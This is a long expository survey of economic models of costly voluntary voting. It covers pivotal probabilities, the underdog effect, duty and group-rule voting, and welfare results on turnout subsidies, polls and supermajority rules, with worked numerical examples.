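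Duty can also create a turnout gap that has nothing to do with intensity. If p is one in a million, and D is $1 for A's supporters and $3 for B's, turnout is again about 20% and 60%, and B wins 240 to 120. B would win by the same margin even if everyone had the same amount at stake.

### Olson and the advantage of small groups

Mancur Olson had used similar reasoning about pressure groups in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a tariff is worth $1 million to each of ten steelmakers and costs each of 20 million customers $1. The steelmakers gain $10 million in total and the customers lose $20 million. If a lobbying campaign costs $500,000, any one steelmaker would be willing to pay for it alone. A campaign against the tariff might save the customers $20 million, but each would save only $1, whether or not they contributed.

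Olson concluded that small groups with concentrated stakes organise more easily. Large groups usually have to compel people to contribute, as a union with compulsory membership does, or offer members something that others can't get, such as cheap insurance. Each steelmaker cares far more than each customer, but the steelmakers have less at stake in total, so their success makes the country worse off.

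Olson's logic explains why small groups do well at lobbying, but not why their members would vote. A steelmaker with more at stake can spend more on lobbying, and each dollar adds something to the campaign whatever the others give. A voter can cast only one vote, which makes no difference unless the result is extremely close. Numbers also count for more at the polls, where the owners of ten steelmakers would have little chance against 20 million customers. Olson's logic does apply to turnout when an organised group pays to bring sympathetic voters to the polls.

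### The turnout game

The first row of the table overstates the chance of a tie. If people expect B to win by 120 votes, they should put that chance at far less than one in a trillion, not one in 1,000. Without a sense of duty, hardly anyone would then vote. But if nobody else votes, a single vote decides the election, and someone will want to cast it. The chance p therefore depends on turnout, which also depends on p.

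The economist John Ledyard built this into a model in papers from 1981 and 1984. In *A strategic calculus of voting*, Palfrey and Rosenthal (1983) credit him with spotting the error in earlier work, which calculated p as if everyone voted and then concluded that nobody should. They call the resulting puzzle "a logical fallacy" rather than "a true paradox".

Competition with the other side encourages people to vote, and the chance to free-ride on their own side discourages them. Both effects appear in very small elections. With one voter on each side and a cost of voting below half of what each has at stake, both vote. The result is a tie, as it would have been if both had stayed home. With two voters on the same side and no opponents, each would prefer that the other vote. In one equilibrium, each votes with a probability that falls as the cost rises.

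The full game with private costs has four steps:

1. Each person learns their own voting cost but knows only how other people's costs are distributed.
2. Each person votes if the cost is below a cutoff, which equals half the pivotal probability times v.
3. The cutoffs on both sides determine how many people are likely to vote, and so how likely a tie or a one-vote margin is.
4. In equilibrium, the pivotal probabilities that result from everyone's cutoffs are the same ones that people used to set them.

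Suppose A has two supporters and B has one. Everyone has an intensity of 1, and each person's cost is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. Each person's probability of voting then equals their cutoff, which is a for each of A's supporters and b for B's supporter.

A vote for A is wasted only if A's other supporter votes and B's does not, which has probability a(1 − b). A vote for B is wasted only if both of A's supporters vote, which has probability a². In every other case one more vote makes or breaks a tie, so

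a = ½[1 − a(1 − b)] and b = ½(1 − a²).

The solution is a = 0.39 and b = 0.42, so B's supporter is slightly more likely to vote than each of A's, although they all care equally. A wins about 63% of the time. If B's supporter had an intensity of 3, she would always vote, and each of A's supporters would vote half the time, up from 39%. B's chance of winning would rise from 37% to 50%.

### The underdog effect

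The higher turnout of the smaller side in this example is the underdog effect. It also appears in large elections when both sides have the same intensity and the same distribution of costs.

An extra vote is more likely to matter for the side expected to lose. Suppose people expect 120 votes for A and 100 for B. An extra vote matters if it breaks a tie or creates one. The chance to break a tie is the same for both sides, but B is more likely to finish one vote behind, where an extra vote would create a tie. If the number of votes on each side follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, B is 1.2 times as likely as A to finish one vote behind.

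Suppose the majority turned out at the same rate as the minority or a higher one. The majority would expect more votes, so the minority's supporters would have a higher pivotal probability, a higher cutoff and higher turnout, which contradicts the assumption. So the minority must vote at a higher rate, but it can't expect to match the majority's vote total. If it did, the majority's supporters would have at least as high a pivotal probability and would vote at least as often, and their greater numbers would put them ahead. The turnout ratio must therefore lie between 1 and the threshold of (1 − s)/s.

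With many voters, the ratio of a minority voter's pivotal probability to a majority voter's is close to the square root of the majority's expected votes divided by the minority's. If voting costs are spread evenly upwards from zero, each side's turnout rate is proportional to its pivotal probability, and the ratio of the minority's turnout rate to the majority's is the cube root of the threshold, the ratio the minority needs to tie. A 40% minority votes at 1.14 times the majority's rate but needs 1.5 times to tie, and a 10% minority votes at about twice the majority's rate but needs nine times.

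A minority may therefore vote at a higher rate even when its members care no more than the majority and find voting no easier.

### One common cost

The underdog effect is much stronger if everybody also has the same voting cost. When some people on each side vote and others stay home, they must all be indifferent between voting and staying home, or everyone on a side would do the same thing. With equal intensities, the pivotal probability must therefore be the same on both sides, which the last example shows is possible only if both sides expect the same number of votes. The turnout ratio then rises to the threshold, even though the intensity ratio is 1. The same mechanism produces even elections at intermediate costs in Gersbach and colleagues' model.

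Palfrey and Rosenthal studied this kind of game when everyone knows the exact size of each side. They found many equilibria, including 11 in one election with only three voters on each side. But in the large elections they examined, turnout was either close to zero or close to twice the minority's share of the population.

For example, suppose the split is 600/400, intensities are equal, and voting costs one-fifth of each person's stake. In one equilibrium, exactly 400 of A's supporters vote, the other 200 stay home, and each of B's supporters votes with a probability of 0.998. Turnout is about 80%. A wins 80% of the time, because the tie breaks in A's favor if even one of B's 400 supporters doesn't vote.

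Much smaller groups can also win. Suppose the status quo survives a tie, voting costs about 37% of each person's stake, and one supporter of the status quo is sure to vote. In one equilibrium, the many supporters of change vote so rarely that they cast only one vote between them on average. The status quo then wins about 74% of the time, because each supporter of change relies on the others to vote. Palfrey and Rosenthal call the winners in such a case an "intense minority", although everyone in their game has equally intense preferences.

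Another surprising feature of their model is that turnout can rise when voting becomes more burdensome. Voters who are indifferent between voting and abstaining stay indifferent only if their probability of being pivotal rises too, and in some equilibria it rises because more of them vote and the race gets closer.

### The paradox of voting

The high-turnout equilibria depend on people knowing a great deal about one another. Palfrey and Rosenthal (1985), in *Voter Participation and Strategic Uncertainty*, made voters uncertain about other people's preferences and costs, and most of the turnout disappeared. In a large electorate, the only people who vote are those whose satisfaction from voting at least roughly equals the cost. The paradox of voting is that the theory implies almost nobody should vote in a large election, but millions of people do.

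Meir and Ghalme describe how quickly p, the chance that one vote decides the election, falls as the number of voters grows. In a perfectly balanced election, p falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of voters. With one million other voters, each equally likely to choose either side, the chance of an exact tie is about one in 1,250, and a voter with $1,000 at stake can expect to gain about 40 cents by voting. If each voter has a 51% chance of choosing A, p falls exponentially, and the chance of a tie among the million is less than one in 10^80.

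The few people who still vote may decide the result for reasons unrelated to intensity. Suppose that 5% of A's 600 supporters and 10% of B's 400 would vote even if their vote had no chance of changing the result. If everyone else stays home, B wins 40 to 30. Meir and Ghalme note that a minority can be almost certain to win if it has more supporters with very low voting costs than the majority does. Greater intensity can't make up for having fewer of these voters, because a higher v adds nothing when p is practically zero. If nobody votes out of duty, intensity can still affect which people with very small costs turn out.

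Ledyard's model also lets candidates choose their policies. According to Wolf and Meir (2026) in *Costly Voting in the Hotelling–Downs Model*, both candidates adopt the policy that maximises total welfare, and nobody votes because the two policies are the same. An intense minority then gets proper weight without voting, because the candidates know that its members would turn out against a policy that hurt them. A referendum doesn't protect the minority in this way, because the two options are fixed before anyone votes.

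### Duty and regret

The simplest way to resolve the paradox is to assume that people vote out of a sense of duty. *The Calculus of Ethical Voting* (Feddersen and Sandroni, 2005) quotes the political scientist André Blais, who concluded that belief in a duty to vote leads many people to vote in almost every election. But Palfrey and Rosenthal doubted that duty could be the whole explanation. If that sense of duty were fixed, the same people would vote every time, but American turnout is higher in presidential elections than in midterms, and higher in contested elections than in uncontested ones. People might feel a stronger duty when an election matters more, but Palfrey and Rosenthal thought this would be very hard to test.

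Even if duty rises with the importance of an election, it may be unrelated to which side a person supports. An intense minority benefits only if its members feel more duty because they have more at stake. If older or better-educated people feel more duty to vote, the side they prefer gains whether or not it has more at stake.

John Ferejohn and Morris Fiorina offered another explanation in 1974, that people vote to avoid the regret of staying home and then seeing their side lose by a single vote. In this model, voters ignore how unlikely that is and vote if the cost is less than a quarter of v. An intensity of 3 therefore triples a person's cutoff, even in an electorate of millions, so turnout would reveal intensity very well. But voters seem to pay attention to the odds. Palfrey and Rosenthal cite evidence that turnout in French legislative elections varied with the expected closeness of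 the race, and that turnout in over 2,000 Oregon school-district referendums varied strongly with community size.

### Voters who think as a group

A person may also ask what everyone on the same side ought to do. In 1977, the economist John Harsanyi modeled voters who follow the rule that would be best for society if they all followed it. In Feddersen and Sandroni's version, the two sides disagree about which candidate is better. Each side chooses a rule of the form "vote if your cost is below this amount", setting the amount that best balances its chance of winning against the total cost of voting. Some people get satisfaction from doing their part, and they follow the rule if that satisfaction exceeds the cost of following it. People whose voting costs are above the amount do their part by staying home.

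Turnout can be high in this model because a rule affects many votes at once. No single vote matters, but a rule that brings out an extra 5% of supporters can change the result. Nobody knows exactly how many people on each side will follow the rule, so slightly higher turnout always improves a side's chances.

This produces an underdog effect for a different reason. Raising turnout by one-hundredth of its present level improves a side's chance of winning by the same amount whether it is the majority or the minority. But the smaller side needs fewer extra trips to do this, so it is worthwhile for that side to ask people with higher costs to vote. Feddersen and Sandroni show that the minority votes at a higher rate but the majority still wins more than half the time. If costs are spread evenly upwards from zero and people on both sides are equally likely to do their part, the ratio of the minority's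 turnout rate to the majority's is the square root of the threshold. For a 40% minority, that ratio is 1.22.

Feddersen and Sandroni assume that the election matters equally to both sides. If B's supporters instead value winning three times as much as A's do, the turnout ratio in the 600/400 example rises to about 2.1. That is above the threshold of 1.5, so B rightly becomes the favourite.

In *A Group Rule–Utilitarian Approach to Voter Turnout*, Coate and Conlin (2004) fitted a model of this type to Texas liquor referendums. In their model, each side considers only its own members' gains and costs. With the same spread of costs and the size of each side known, the turnout ratio equals the square root of the intensity ratio. If B's supporters cared three times as much as A's, they would vote at 1.73 times the rate and B would be the favourite. If they cared twice as much, the ratio would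 be only 1.41 and A would be the favourite, even though B's supporters would have 800 units at stake against A's 600. Group-minded voting helps an intense minority in both versions of the model, but in this version it may not help enough to make the minority the favourite.

It can also help a minority that is better at persuading its members to do their part. If 80% of one side and 40% of the other feel bound by their side's rule, the turnout gap will partly reflect that difference rather than what people have at stake.

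### Uncertainty about support

Voters can also care about everyone's welfare and still decide individually. In *Altruism and Voting* (Evren 2012), each altruistic voter multiplies her chance of changing the result by the benefit to the whole society. Suppose a voter thinks the right winner would bring $10 to each of one million people, and she weights each person's benefit a tenth as much as her own. If her chance of changing the result is one in a million, voting is worth about $1 to her. It would be worth a thousandth of a cent to someone who cared only about his own $10.

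This works only if p doesn't fall too quickly as the electorate grows. Evren assumes that nobody knows what share of each side's supporters is altruistic. A wide range of results is then possible, and p falls in inverse proportion to the number of people. The total benefit grows in proportion to the number of people, so the two effects cancel and turnout stays substantial however large the electorate is. If everyone knew the altruistic shares, p would usually fall exponentially and turnout would collapse again.

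Uncertainty alone doesn't give selfish voters enough reason to turn out in a large electorate. If p, the chance that one vote decides the election, is one in a million, a trip to the polls that costs $2 is worthwhile only for someone with more than $2 million at stake.

Evren finds that the minority again has higher expected turnout, and that this can remain true when people differ widely in intensity. But an altruistic voter's turnout depends on how she thinks the result would affect society, so mistaken fears can raise a minority's turnout here too.

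People may also overestimate how much their vote matters. In a large field experiment, Alan Gerber and colleagues (2020) found that people greatly overestimate the chance of a close result. Citing this finding, Meir and Ghalme consider voters who believe they have a real chance of deciding any election that looks close, however many people take part. Such voters can sustain high turnout, but they produce nearly tied elections.

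An intense minority can lose its advantage this way. In the 600/400 example without duty, B leads by two to one when everyone thinks p is one in 1,000. If the race looks close enough for people to think p is one in 300, voting is worth $10 to each of B's supporters and $3.33 to each of A's. All 400 of B's supporters then vote, so caring three times as much can't add any more votes. Two-thirds of A's 600 supporters also vote, and the result is a tie at 400 each.

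## First welfare results, 1999 to 2010: decisive minorities and excess turnout

Around 2000, economists began to use the turnout game to judge how voluntary voting affects welfare. They usually measured welfare as people's total gain from the winning option minus voters' total voting costs. Voluntary voting therefore does badly if the wrong option wins or if people spend more effort on voting than the decision is worth. The early results seemed to contradict one another. Some economists found that people vote too much and others that they vote too little, while Campbell found that a tiny minority could decide a large election.

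### How a few people can decide a large election

Campbell (1999), in *Large Electorates and Decisive Minorities*, studied large elections in which one side's supporters find voting less burdensome, relative to what they have at stake, than the other side's supporters. The side with this advantage almost certainly wins, even if most people support the other option. Grüner and Tröger (2018), in *Linear Voting Rules*, sum up the result by saying that the most strongly affected voters dominate the election.

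In the turnout game, a person votes if half the pivotal probability exceeds c/v, the cost of voting as a share of the stake. For someone with $1,500 at stake and a $15 trip to the polls, c/v is 0.01, so they vote only if the pivotal probability is above 2%.

Suppose that a million people are choosing between A and B, and that voting costs each of them $15. A has 900,000 supporters, whose intensities are spread evenly between $0 and $1,000. B has 100,000 supporters, whose intensities are spread evenly between $0 and $1,500. In total, A's supporters have $450 million at stake and B's have $75 million, so A is the utilitarian choice by six to one. With voluntary voting, B nearly always wins, for the following reasons:

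1. If tens of thousands of people voted, a tie would be so unlikely that nobody could expect to gain $15 by voting. The number of voters therefore stays small, however large the electorate is.
2. The few who vote come from the very top of each side's range. They are A's supporters with almost $1,000 at stake and B's supporters with almost $1,500.
3. The last person to vote on each side must be roughly indifferent between voting and staying home. This requires a pivotal probability of about 3% for A's supporters and 2% for B's.
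4. A's supporters can have the higher pivotal probability only if A is expected to lose.

Krasa and Polborn (2009), in *Is mandatory voting better than voluntary voting?*, solved the equations for cost-to-stake ratios of 0.015 and 0.010, the lowest on each side in this example. On average, A gets 7.5 votes, B gets 17.1, and B wins about 97.5% of the time. If voting cost only $1.50, B would win more than 99% of the time.

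The number of supporters on each side has almost no effect on this result, as long as both groups are large. B would do about as well with 10,000 supporters as with 100,000. Average intensity has no effect either, because everyone below the top of the range stays home. Turnout here reveals the intensity of only about 25 people in a million.

B's supporters also don't need to care more. If everyone's intensities ranged from $0 to $1,000, but voting cost B's supporters $10 and A's $15, the lowest ratios would again be 0.010 and 0.015, and B would win just as often. If the lowest ratio is the same on both sides, each option's chance of winning approaches one half as the electorate grows, even when nine people in ten prefer A. Taylor and Yildirim likewise found in *A Unified Analysis of Rational Voting with Private Values and Group-Specific Costs* (2010) that in a very large electorate only the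 people with the lowest voting cost in each group matter.

So few voters are easily outnumbered. Kaplow and Kominers object that even a slight satisfaction from voting undoes results of this kind, because many people then vote whether or not they might be pivotal. If one person in a thousand on each side voted out of duty, A would start with 900 votes and B with 100, and B's 17 keenest supporters would not change the result.

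### Why turnout can be too high

In *Costly Voting* (2001, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2004), Börgers removed any difference between the two sides. Everyone cares equally strongly about the outcome and is equally likely to prefer either option, and voting costs vary from person to person in the same way on both sides. He found that voluntary voting is better than compulsory voting in this setting, but that people still vote more than is good for the group.

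An example with three neighbours shows why. Dina, Eli and Fay are choosing between two colours for a shared fence. Each has an intensity of 1 and is equally likely to prefer either colour, and a coin toss settles ties. The table shows what Dina can expect to gain by voting, before subtracting her voting cost, and how her vote affects the other two.

| Who else votes | Dina's expected gain | Expected effect on Eli and Fay combined |
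|---|---|---|
| Nobody | +½ | 0 |
| One of them | +¼ | −¼ |
| Both | +¼ | 0 |

If only Eli votes, he gets his way for certain. Dina's vote changes this only if she disagrees with him, which happens half the time. Her vote then makes a tie, so she gains ½ and Eli loses ½. Fay is equally likely to be on either side, so on average she neither gains nor loses. The three together gain nothing, yet Dina has spent time and effort voting. Economists call Eli's loss a negative externality, meaning harm to someone else, which Dina therefore ignores.

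The same effect appears in Eli's chance of deciding the result. His vote certainly matters when he is the only voter, but once Dina votes too, it matters only if they disagree.

If each of the others votes with probability p, Dina's expected gain from voting is

½(1 − p) + ¼p².

This falls as p rises. Suppose each person's voting cost is equally likely to be anything between 0 and ½. In equilibrium, each neighbour votes if their cost is below 0.29, which happens 59% of the time.

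| | Turnout | Chance of getting the preferred colour | Average voting cost per person | Welfare per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss, no vote | 0% | 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Best possible turnout | 42% | 64% | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| Voluntary voting | 59% | 67% | 0.09 | 0.59 |
| Compulsory voting | 100% | 75% | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Compulsory voting gives the most accurate result, but here it is no better than tossing a coin, because the extra accuracy doesn't justify the added burden of voting. It leaves every neighbour worse off than voluntary voting would, however burdensome they find voting. The votes of people who would have voted anyway matter less because more people vote. For people who would have stayed home, the burden of voting outweighs what they gain from it.

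When everyone cares equally about the outcome, there is no intense minority for voluntary voting to help, so its only advantage is the effort it saves. That advantage is large only because neither option is expected to be much more popular than the other. In an electorate of a million people who are each equally likely to prefer A or B, the two sides typically differ by only about 800 people. If everyone has $1,000 at stake, choosing the more popular option instead of tossing a coin is worth 40 cents per person on average, too little to justify a trip to the polls. If 60% prefer A, choosing A instead of tossing a coin is worth $100 per person.

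Börgers also assumes that people disagree because they want different things. If they partly share a goal and each knows something about how to reach it, another vote adds information that everyone can use. Ghosal and Lockwood found that when voters fully share a goal, this benefit always outweighs the harm Börgers identified. Everybody would then be better off if turnout were slightly higher than it is under voluntary voting.

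### Why the larger side votes too little

Krasa and Polborn kept Börgers's equal intensities and varying costs but allowed one option to be more popular. They asked whether a subsidy for voting would raise welfare, treating a fine for abstaining as equivalent. Australia fined non-voters $15 at the time, and in 2006 Arizona's voters had rejected a plan to reward voting with a $1 million prize for one randomly chosen voter. In the model, the money only passes from some citizens to others, so a subsidy changes welfare only by changing who votes.

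Suppose that everyone in the 600/400 example has an intensity of 1 and 50 people on each side vote. The other 550 supporters of A and 350 supporters of B stay home. If one more of A's supporters votes and makes or breaks a tie, A's chance of winning rises by ½. A's non-voting supporters gain 275 in total and B's lose 175, for a net gain of 100. The new voter considers only their own gain of ½. The harm that Börgers identified remains, but it is tiny by comparison, since the other voters together lose at most ½.

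If one more of B's supporters votes, non-voters lose 100. The majority therefore votes too little and the minority too much. Krasa and Polborn's subsidy can improve the result even when no one knows which side is larger, because it attracts more people from the side with more non-voters. If it brings in a tenth of each side's non-voters, A gains 55 votes and B gains 35, so A leads by 105 to 85.

The problem is worst when everybody agrees. In an electorate of a million people who all prefer A, with voting costs that start at 5% of each person's stake, one vote would be enough to elect A, but everyone would rather someone else cast it. If nobody votes, a coin toss decides, so a person's vote matters only when nobody else votes. Voting is therefore worthwhile only if there is a 10% chance that nobody else votes, which leaves about a 5% chance that the option nobody wants will win. The expected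 loss is 50,000 times one person's stake. A voting subsidy worth 1% of the stake cuts the chance of the wrong result by about one percentage point.

Dividing the benefit between the two sides in proportion to their votes would not solve this problem. Faravelli and Sánchez-Pagés (2012), in *(Don't) Make My Vote Count*, compared this rule with majority rule. As one side's expected share of supporters approaches zero, the two rules produce the same welfare. When the sides are about equal, majority rule does better.

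Krasa and Polborn proved that in a large enough electorate, some subsidy improves welfare unless support is exactly even. As the electorate grows, the best subsidy approaches the lowest voting cost, so they don't conclude that everyone should vote. A payment slightly above that cost attracts a small random sample of the population. If 1% of a million people vote and 60% of them prefer A, A wins by about 6,000 votes to 4,000, and the less popular option has practically no chance of winning.

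The case for a subsidy is weaker in small groups. Krasa and Polborn give an example with 20 people and voting costs between 1% and 5% of their stakes. When support is nearly even, everyone votes anyway and a subsidy has no effect. When each person has about a 60% chance of preferring A, a few people with high costs start to stay home, and a subsidy that gets them to vote reduces welfare slightly. When support is more lopsided, a subsidy helps.

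A small subsidy can also do harm if one side finds voting easier. If A's supporters have costs of 1% to 2% of their stakes and B's have costs of 1.5% to 2.5%, a payment of 1.4% brings only A's supporters to the polls. If A's support is equally likely to be anywhere from 40% to 60%, Krasa and Polborn calculate that the best subsidy is about 2.48%. All of A's supporters and 98% of B's then vote, which is close to the result of compulsory voting.

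The argument also depends on equal intensities. If B's 400 supporters each have an intensity of 3, the 350 who stay home have 1,050 units at stake, against 550 for A's non-voters. One more pivotal vote for A now leaves the non-voters 250 units worse off. A subsidy that makes turnout more representative would help A win even though B is the utilitarian choice.

### How opinion polls can lower welfare

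Goeree and Großer (2007), in *Welfare Reducing Polls*, found that people can make worse choices when they know more about what others want. In their model, everyone has the same voting cost, and people treat their own preference as a clue to what others prefer. In the working-paper version, *False Consensus Voting and Welfare Reducing Polls*, they report that polls raise expected turnout but lower expected welfare, because they encourage the wrong group to vote.

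Suppose each of 1,000 people has a 60% chance of preferring the more popular of two options, but nobody knows which option that is. Everyone cares equally about the outcome, and voting costs each person about 2.8% of their stake. Supporters of both options are in the same position, so they vote at the same rate, about 4%. A poll then reveals that the more popular option is A.

| | Without a poll | With a poll |
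|---|---|---|
| Turnout of A's supporters | 4% | 17% |
| Turnout of B's supporters | 4% | 25% |
| Expected votes | A 24, B 16 | A 100, B 100 |
| A's chance of winning | 90% | 50% |

After the poll, B's supporters know that they are the smaller side, and A's supporters know that they can rely on others to vote. As in other elections with equal intensities and one common voting cost, both sides then expect the same number of votes. Turnout rises fivefold, as does the total effort spent on voting, and the less popular option wins half the time instead of a tenth of the time.

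This harm depends on the larger side staying home when a poll shows it ahead. In laboratory experiments, Agranov, Goeree and colleagues (2017), in *What Makes Voters Turn Out*, found that people were more likely to vote when they expected their side to be further ahead. Polls therefore raised turnout among the expected majority and, contrary to the theory, did not reduce welfare. In another experiment, Großer and Schram (2010) found that polls raised turnout overall. When polls showed that the two sides were equal, turnout was high and welfare was lower than without a poll. When support was more uneven, polls did not reduce welfare, although the theory predicts the most harm in that case.

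### When the underdog effect reverses

The minority's higher turnout in these models depends on its members caring roughly as much about the outcome as the majority's members do. Grüner and Tröger describe a case that Taylor and Yildirim studied, in which each person is equally likely to prefer either option but one side's supporters generally have stronger preferences. The side that cares less then votes at a lower rate and is expected to lose.

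To see why, suppose the less keen side voted at the same rate as the other side or a higher one. Its expected vote would be at least as large, so its supporters would be no more likely to be pivotal. They would also have less to gain, so a smaller share of them would vote, which contradicts the assumption.

The underdog effect still reduces the keener side's lead in turnout. With 500 people on each side, intensities of 1 and 3, and voting costs spread evenly upwards from zero, the keener side votes at about 2.1 times the other side's rate, rather than three times.

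When the two sides differ in size, there is a point at which the smaller one stops voting at a higher rate. Using the approximation that pivotal probabilities vary with the square root of the vote ratio,

turnout ratio = (intensity ratio)^(2/3) × (threshold)^(1/3),

where the threshold is again (1 − s)/s. For a 40% minority the turnout ratio falls below 1 when the minority's average intensity is less than about 82% of the majority's. If it is half the majority's, the minority votes at only 72% of the majority's rate. A higher turnout rate is therefore some evidence that a minority isn't much less intense than the majority, provided both sides find voting equally easy.

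### Why the verdicts differ

The authors asked similar questions about different electorates.

| | Expected support | Voting costs | Intensities | Electorate | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campbell | Even or uneven | One side may have an advantage | One side may have an advantage | Large | The side with the lowest costs relative to its stakes wins |
| Börgers | Even | Same range on both sides | Equal | Any size | Turnout is too high, but compulsory voting is worse |
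| Krasa and Polborn | Usually uneven | Same range on both sides, above zero | Equal | Mainly large | Turnout is too low and a subsidy helps |
| Goeree and Großer | Uneven, but unknown without a poll | Same for everyone | Equal | Any size | Polls can encourage the wrong side to vote |
| Taylor and Yildirim, reversal | Even | Same on both sides | Higher on one side | Any size | The keener side votes at a higher rate |

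Börgers differs from Krasa and Polborn mainly in assuming that the two sides have equal support. Under that assumption, non-voters are split equally between the sides, so one more vote does them no good on average. When support is uneven, most non-voters are on the same side, and one more vote soon helps them more than it harms other voters.

The size of the electorate matters relative to the voting cost. Grüner and Tröger consider an electorate of fixed size and a very small cost, so nearly everyone votes even without compulsion. They prove that voluntary voting is better than compulsory voting if the majority required for change already reflects how much each side has at stake on average. Krasa and Polborn keep the cost fixed and let the electorate grow until hardly anyone votes, which leaves much more for a subsidy to correct.

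The lowest possible voting cost is just as important. When it is above zero, only the people at the extreme end of each side vote in a large election, so everyone else's intensity has no effect on the result. If costs run down to zero in the same way on both sides, some people at every level of intensity vote, and Krishna and Morgan conclude, contrary to Campbell, that the utilitarian choice wins.

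In all of these models, the decision to vote depends on the chance of being pivotal, an assumption that suits a committee or a small association better than a nation. Kaplow and Kominers cite estimates that one vote had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 US presidential election, and that the chance is about 1 in 89,000 in elections to the House of Representatives. In the 2008 presidential election, the chance ranged from about 1 in 10 million in some states to less than 1 in a billion in others, but turnout varied far less.

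Krasa and Polborn recognised this problem, pointing out that if everyone found voting costly, Democrats should have a good chance of winning presidential elections in Utah, where Republicans consistently win. They therefore also considered an electorate in which some people enjoy voting and the rest find it costly. Suppose that 30% enjoy voting and 55% of them prefer B, while 65% of everyone else prefers A. B wins when voting is voluntary, although 59% of the population prefers A. A subsidy equal to the lowest voting cost attracts hardly anyone, so B still wins. If the subsidy is large enough to bring everyone to the polls, A wins. When both sides care equally about the outcome, this raises welfare if the average voting cost of the additional voters is small enough relative to what is at stake.

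## When turnout makes majority rule follow total welfare: results from 2012 to 2025

In Campbell's model, a side's total intensity has no effect on a large election, because only the people with the lowest voting costs relative to their stakes turn out. Krishna and Morgan reached the opposite conclusion by assuming that some people on both sides have voting costs close to zero. In their 2012 draft, they proved that the utilitarian choice then wins with probability approaching one as the electorate grows, even if most people oppose it. In the published 2015 version, they allowed for more uncertainty about how many people can vote. They identified conditions on the distributions of intensities, costs and electorate sizes that guarantee this result, and showed that the utilitarian choice can lose when those conditions don't hold.

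### The proof with evenly spread costs

As in the turnout game, a person votes if their voting cost c is below half the pivotal probability times their intensity v. Suppose that voting costs are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, with the same distribution on both sides and at every intensity. The probability of voting is then proportional to the cutoff, so someone with an intensity of 3 is three times as likely to vote as someone on the same side with an intensity of 1.

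Adding up everyone on a side, the expected number of votes is proportional to the side's total intensity times its pivotal probability. Therefore

(B's expected votes) / (A's expected votes) = (B's total intensity) / (A's total intensity) × (B's pivotal probability) / (A's pivotal probability).

Suppose that B is the utilitarian choice, so the first fraction on the right is above 1. If A got at least as many votes as B, the underdog effect would give B's supporters a pivotal probability at least as high as that of A's supporters, and the last fraction would be at least 1. The right-hand side would then be above 1, which means that B gets more votes than A, a contradiction. So B must be ahead. The same argument with the letters swapped shows that A must be ahead when A is the utilitarian choice. It applies to every equilibrium and to an electorate of any size.

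The underdog effect can narrow the better option's lead but never reverse it. Under the square-root approximation used earlier, the turnout ratio lies between the intensity ratio and the threshold, so it is above the threshold exactly when the intensity ratio is, as the two-ratio test requires.

Krishna and Morgan's example of a 10% minority shows how closely turnout follows the strength of voters' preferences. Because the majority is nine times as large, the minority's choice, B, gives higher total welfare only if its members care more than nine times as much as the majority's, and it leads only if they vote at more than nine times the majority's rate. If they care ten times as much, they vote at about 9.7 times the majority's rate, and B leads. If they care eight times as much, they vote at 8.3 times the majority's rate, and the majority's choice, A, leads.

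### From a small lead to a near-certain win

The side with more expected votes can still lose by chance. The table applies the split of 60% with an intensity of 1 and 40% with an intensity of 3 to electorates of different sizes. One unit of intensity is worth $1,000, and voting costs are spread evenly between $0 and $100.

| Eligible people | Expected votes, A | Expected votes, B | Turnout | Highest cost at which B's supporters vote | B's chance of winning |
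|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 33 | 52 | 8.5% | $13 | 98% |
| 100,000 | 81 | 128 | 0.2% | 32 cents | over 99.9% |
| 10 million | 137 | 218 | 0.004% | half a cent | over 99.99% |

As the electorate grows, the share of people who vote falls towards zero, but the number of voters rises. B's expected lead grows from 19 votes to 81, while the typical random swing in that lead grows only from about 9 votes to 19. Krishna and Morgan had to prove separately that the lead outgrows the swing, because the usual law of large numbers assumes that each person's chance of voting stays the same as the electorate grows.

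The falling cutoffs also explain why costs no longer have to be spread evenly over their whole range. In the largest electorate, a cost of $5 and a cost of $50 have the same effect, since both keep a person at home. The result depends only on how many people have costs just above zero, and over such a narrow range almost any smooth distribution is close to even. Krishna and Morgan need only a positive density at zero, where density means the share of people per dollar of voting cost. If 1% of people have costs below $1 and 2% have costs below $2, the density is about 1% per dollar.

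### Why a two-thirds rule counts one side four times

Krishna and Morgan also proved that, among rules requiring a set share of the votes, only majority rule has this property. Suppose that B is the existing policy and that A needs two-thirds of the votes, or twice as many as B, to replace it. In a large election with voluntary and costly voting, this rule gives the welfare of B's supporters four times the weight of the welfare of A's supporters, rather than the double weight one might expect.

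To see why, suppose A gets about 20 votes and B about 10. If the counts are exactly 20 and 10, a coin toss decides the winner. The table shows how much one more vote would raise each option's chance of winning.

| Votes already cast | One more vote for A | One more vote for B |
|---|---|---|
| A 20, B 10 | ½: a tie becomes a win | ½: a tie becomes a win |
| A 19, B 10 | ½: a loss becomes a tie | 0 |
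| A 20, B 9 | 0 | ½: a loss becomes a tie |
| A 19, B 9 | 0 | 1: a loss becomes a win |
| **Total** | **1** | **2** |

When the race is close, these four situations are about equally likely, so a vote for B is twice as likely to change the result as a vote for A. This gives B's supporters twice the incentive to turn out. Since A also needs twice as many votes as B, it wins only if its supporters have more than four times as much at stake in total.

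In general, if A needs k times as many votes as B, the rule multiplies the welfare of B's supporters by k squared. Under a three-quarters rule, k is 3, so their welfare is multiplied by nine. Multiplying it by two would require a threshold of about 59% of the votes.

This effect can defeat a popular proposal. Suppose that 75% of people favour A and everyone cares equally. A clears a two-thirds requirement with compulsory voting, but fails with voluntary voting in a large electorate because its supporters have only three times as much at stake in total as its opponents. It would need the support of more than 80% of the population. Krishna and Morgan mention Florida's supermajority requirement for constitutional amendments. The threshold is 60% of voters, which in their model would give opponents' welfare 2.25 times the weight of supporters' welfare. But people who vote from habit or duty do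 not respond to their chance of being pivotal. If most voters are like that, opponents' protection is closer to what the written rule implies.

### When one side finds voting easier

The theorem needs voting costs to be unrelated to which side people are on. If the two sides have different densities at zero, each side's expected votes are proportional to

total intensity × density of costs at zero × pivotal probability.

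The contradiction argument still works, but the side with the larger product of total intensity and density now wins. A side with twice as many people per dollar just above zero counts as if its members cared twice as much.

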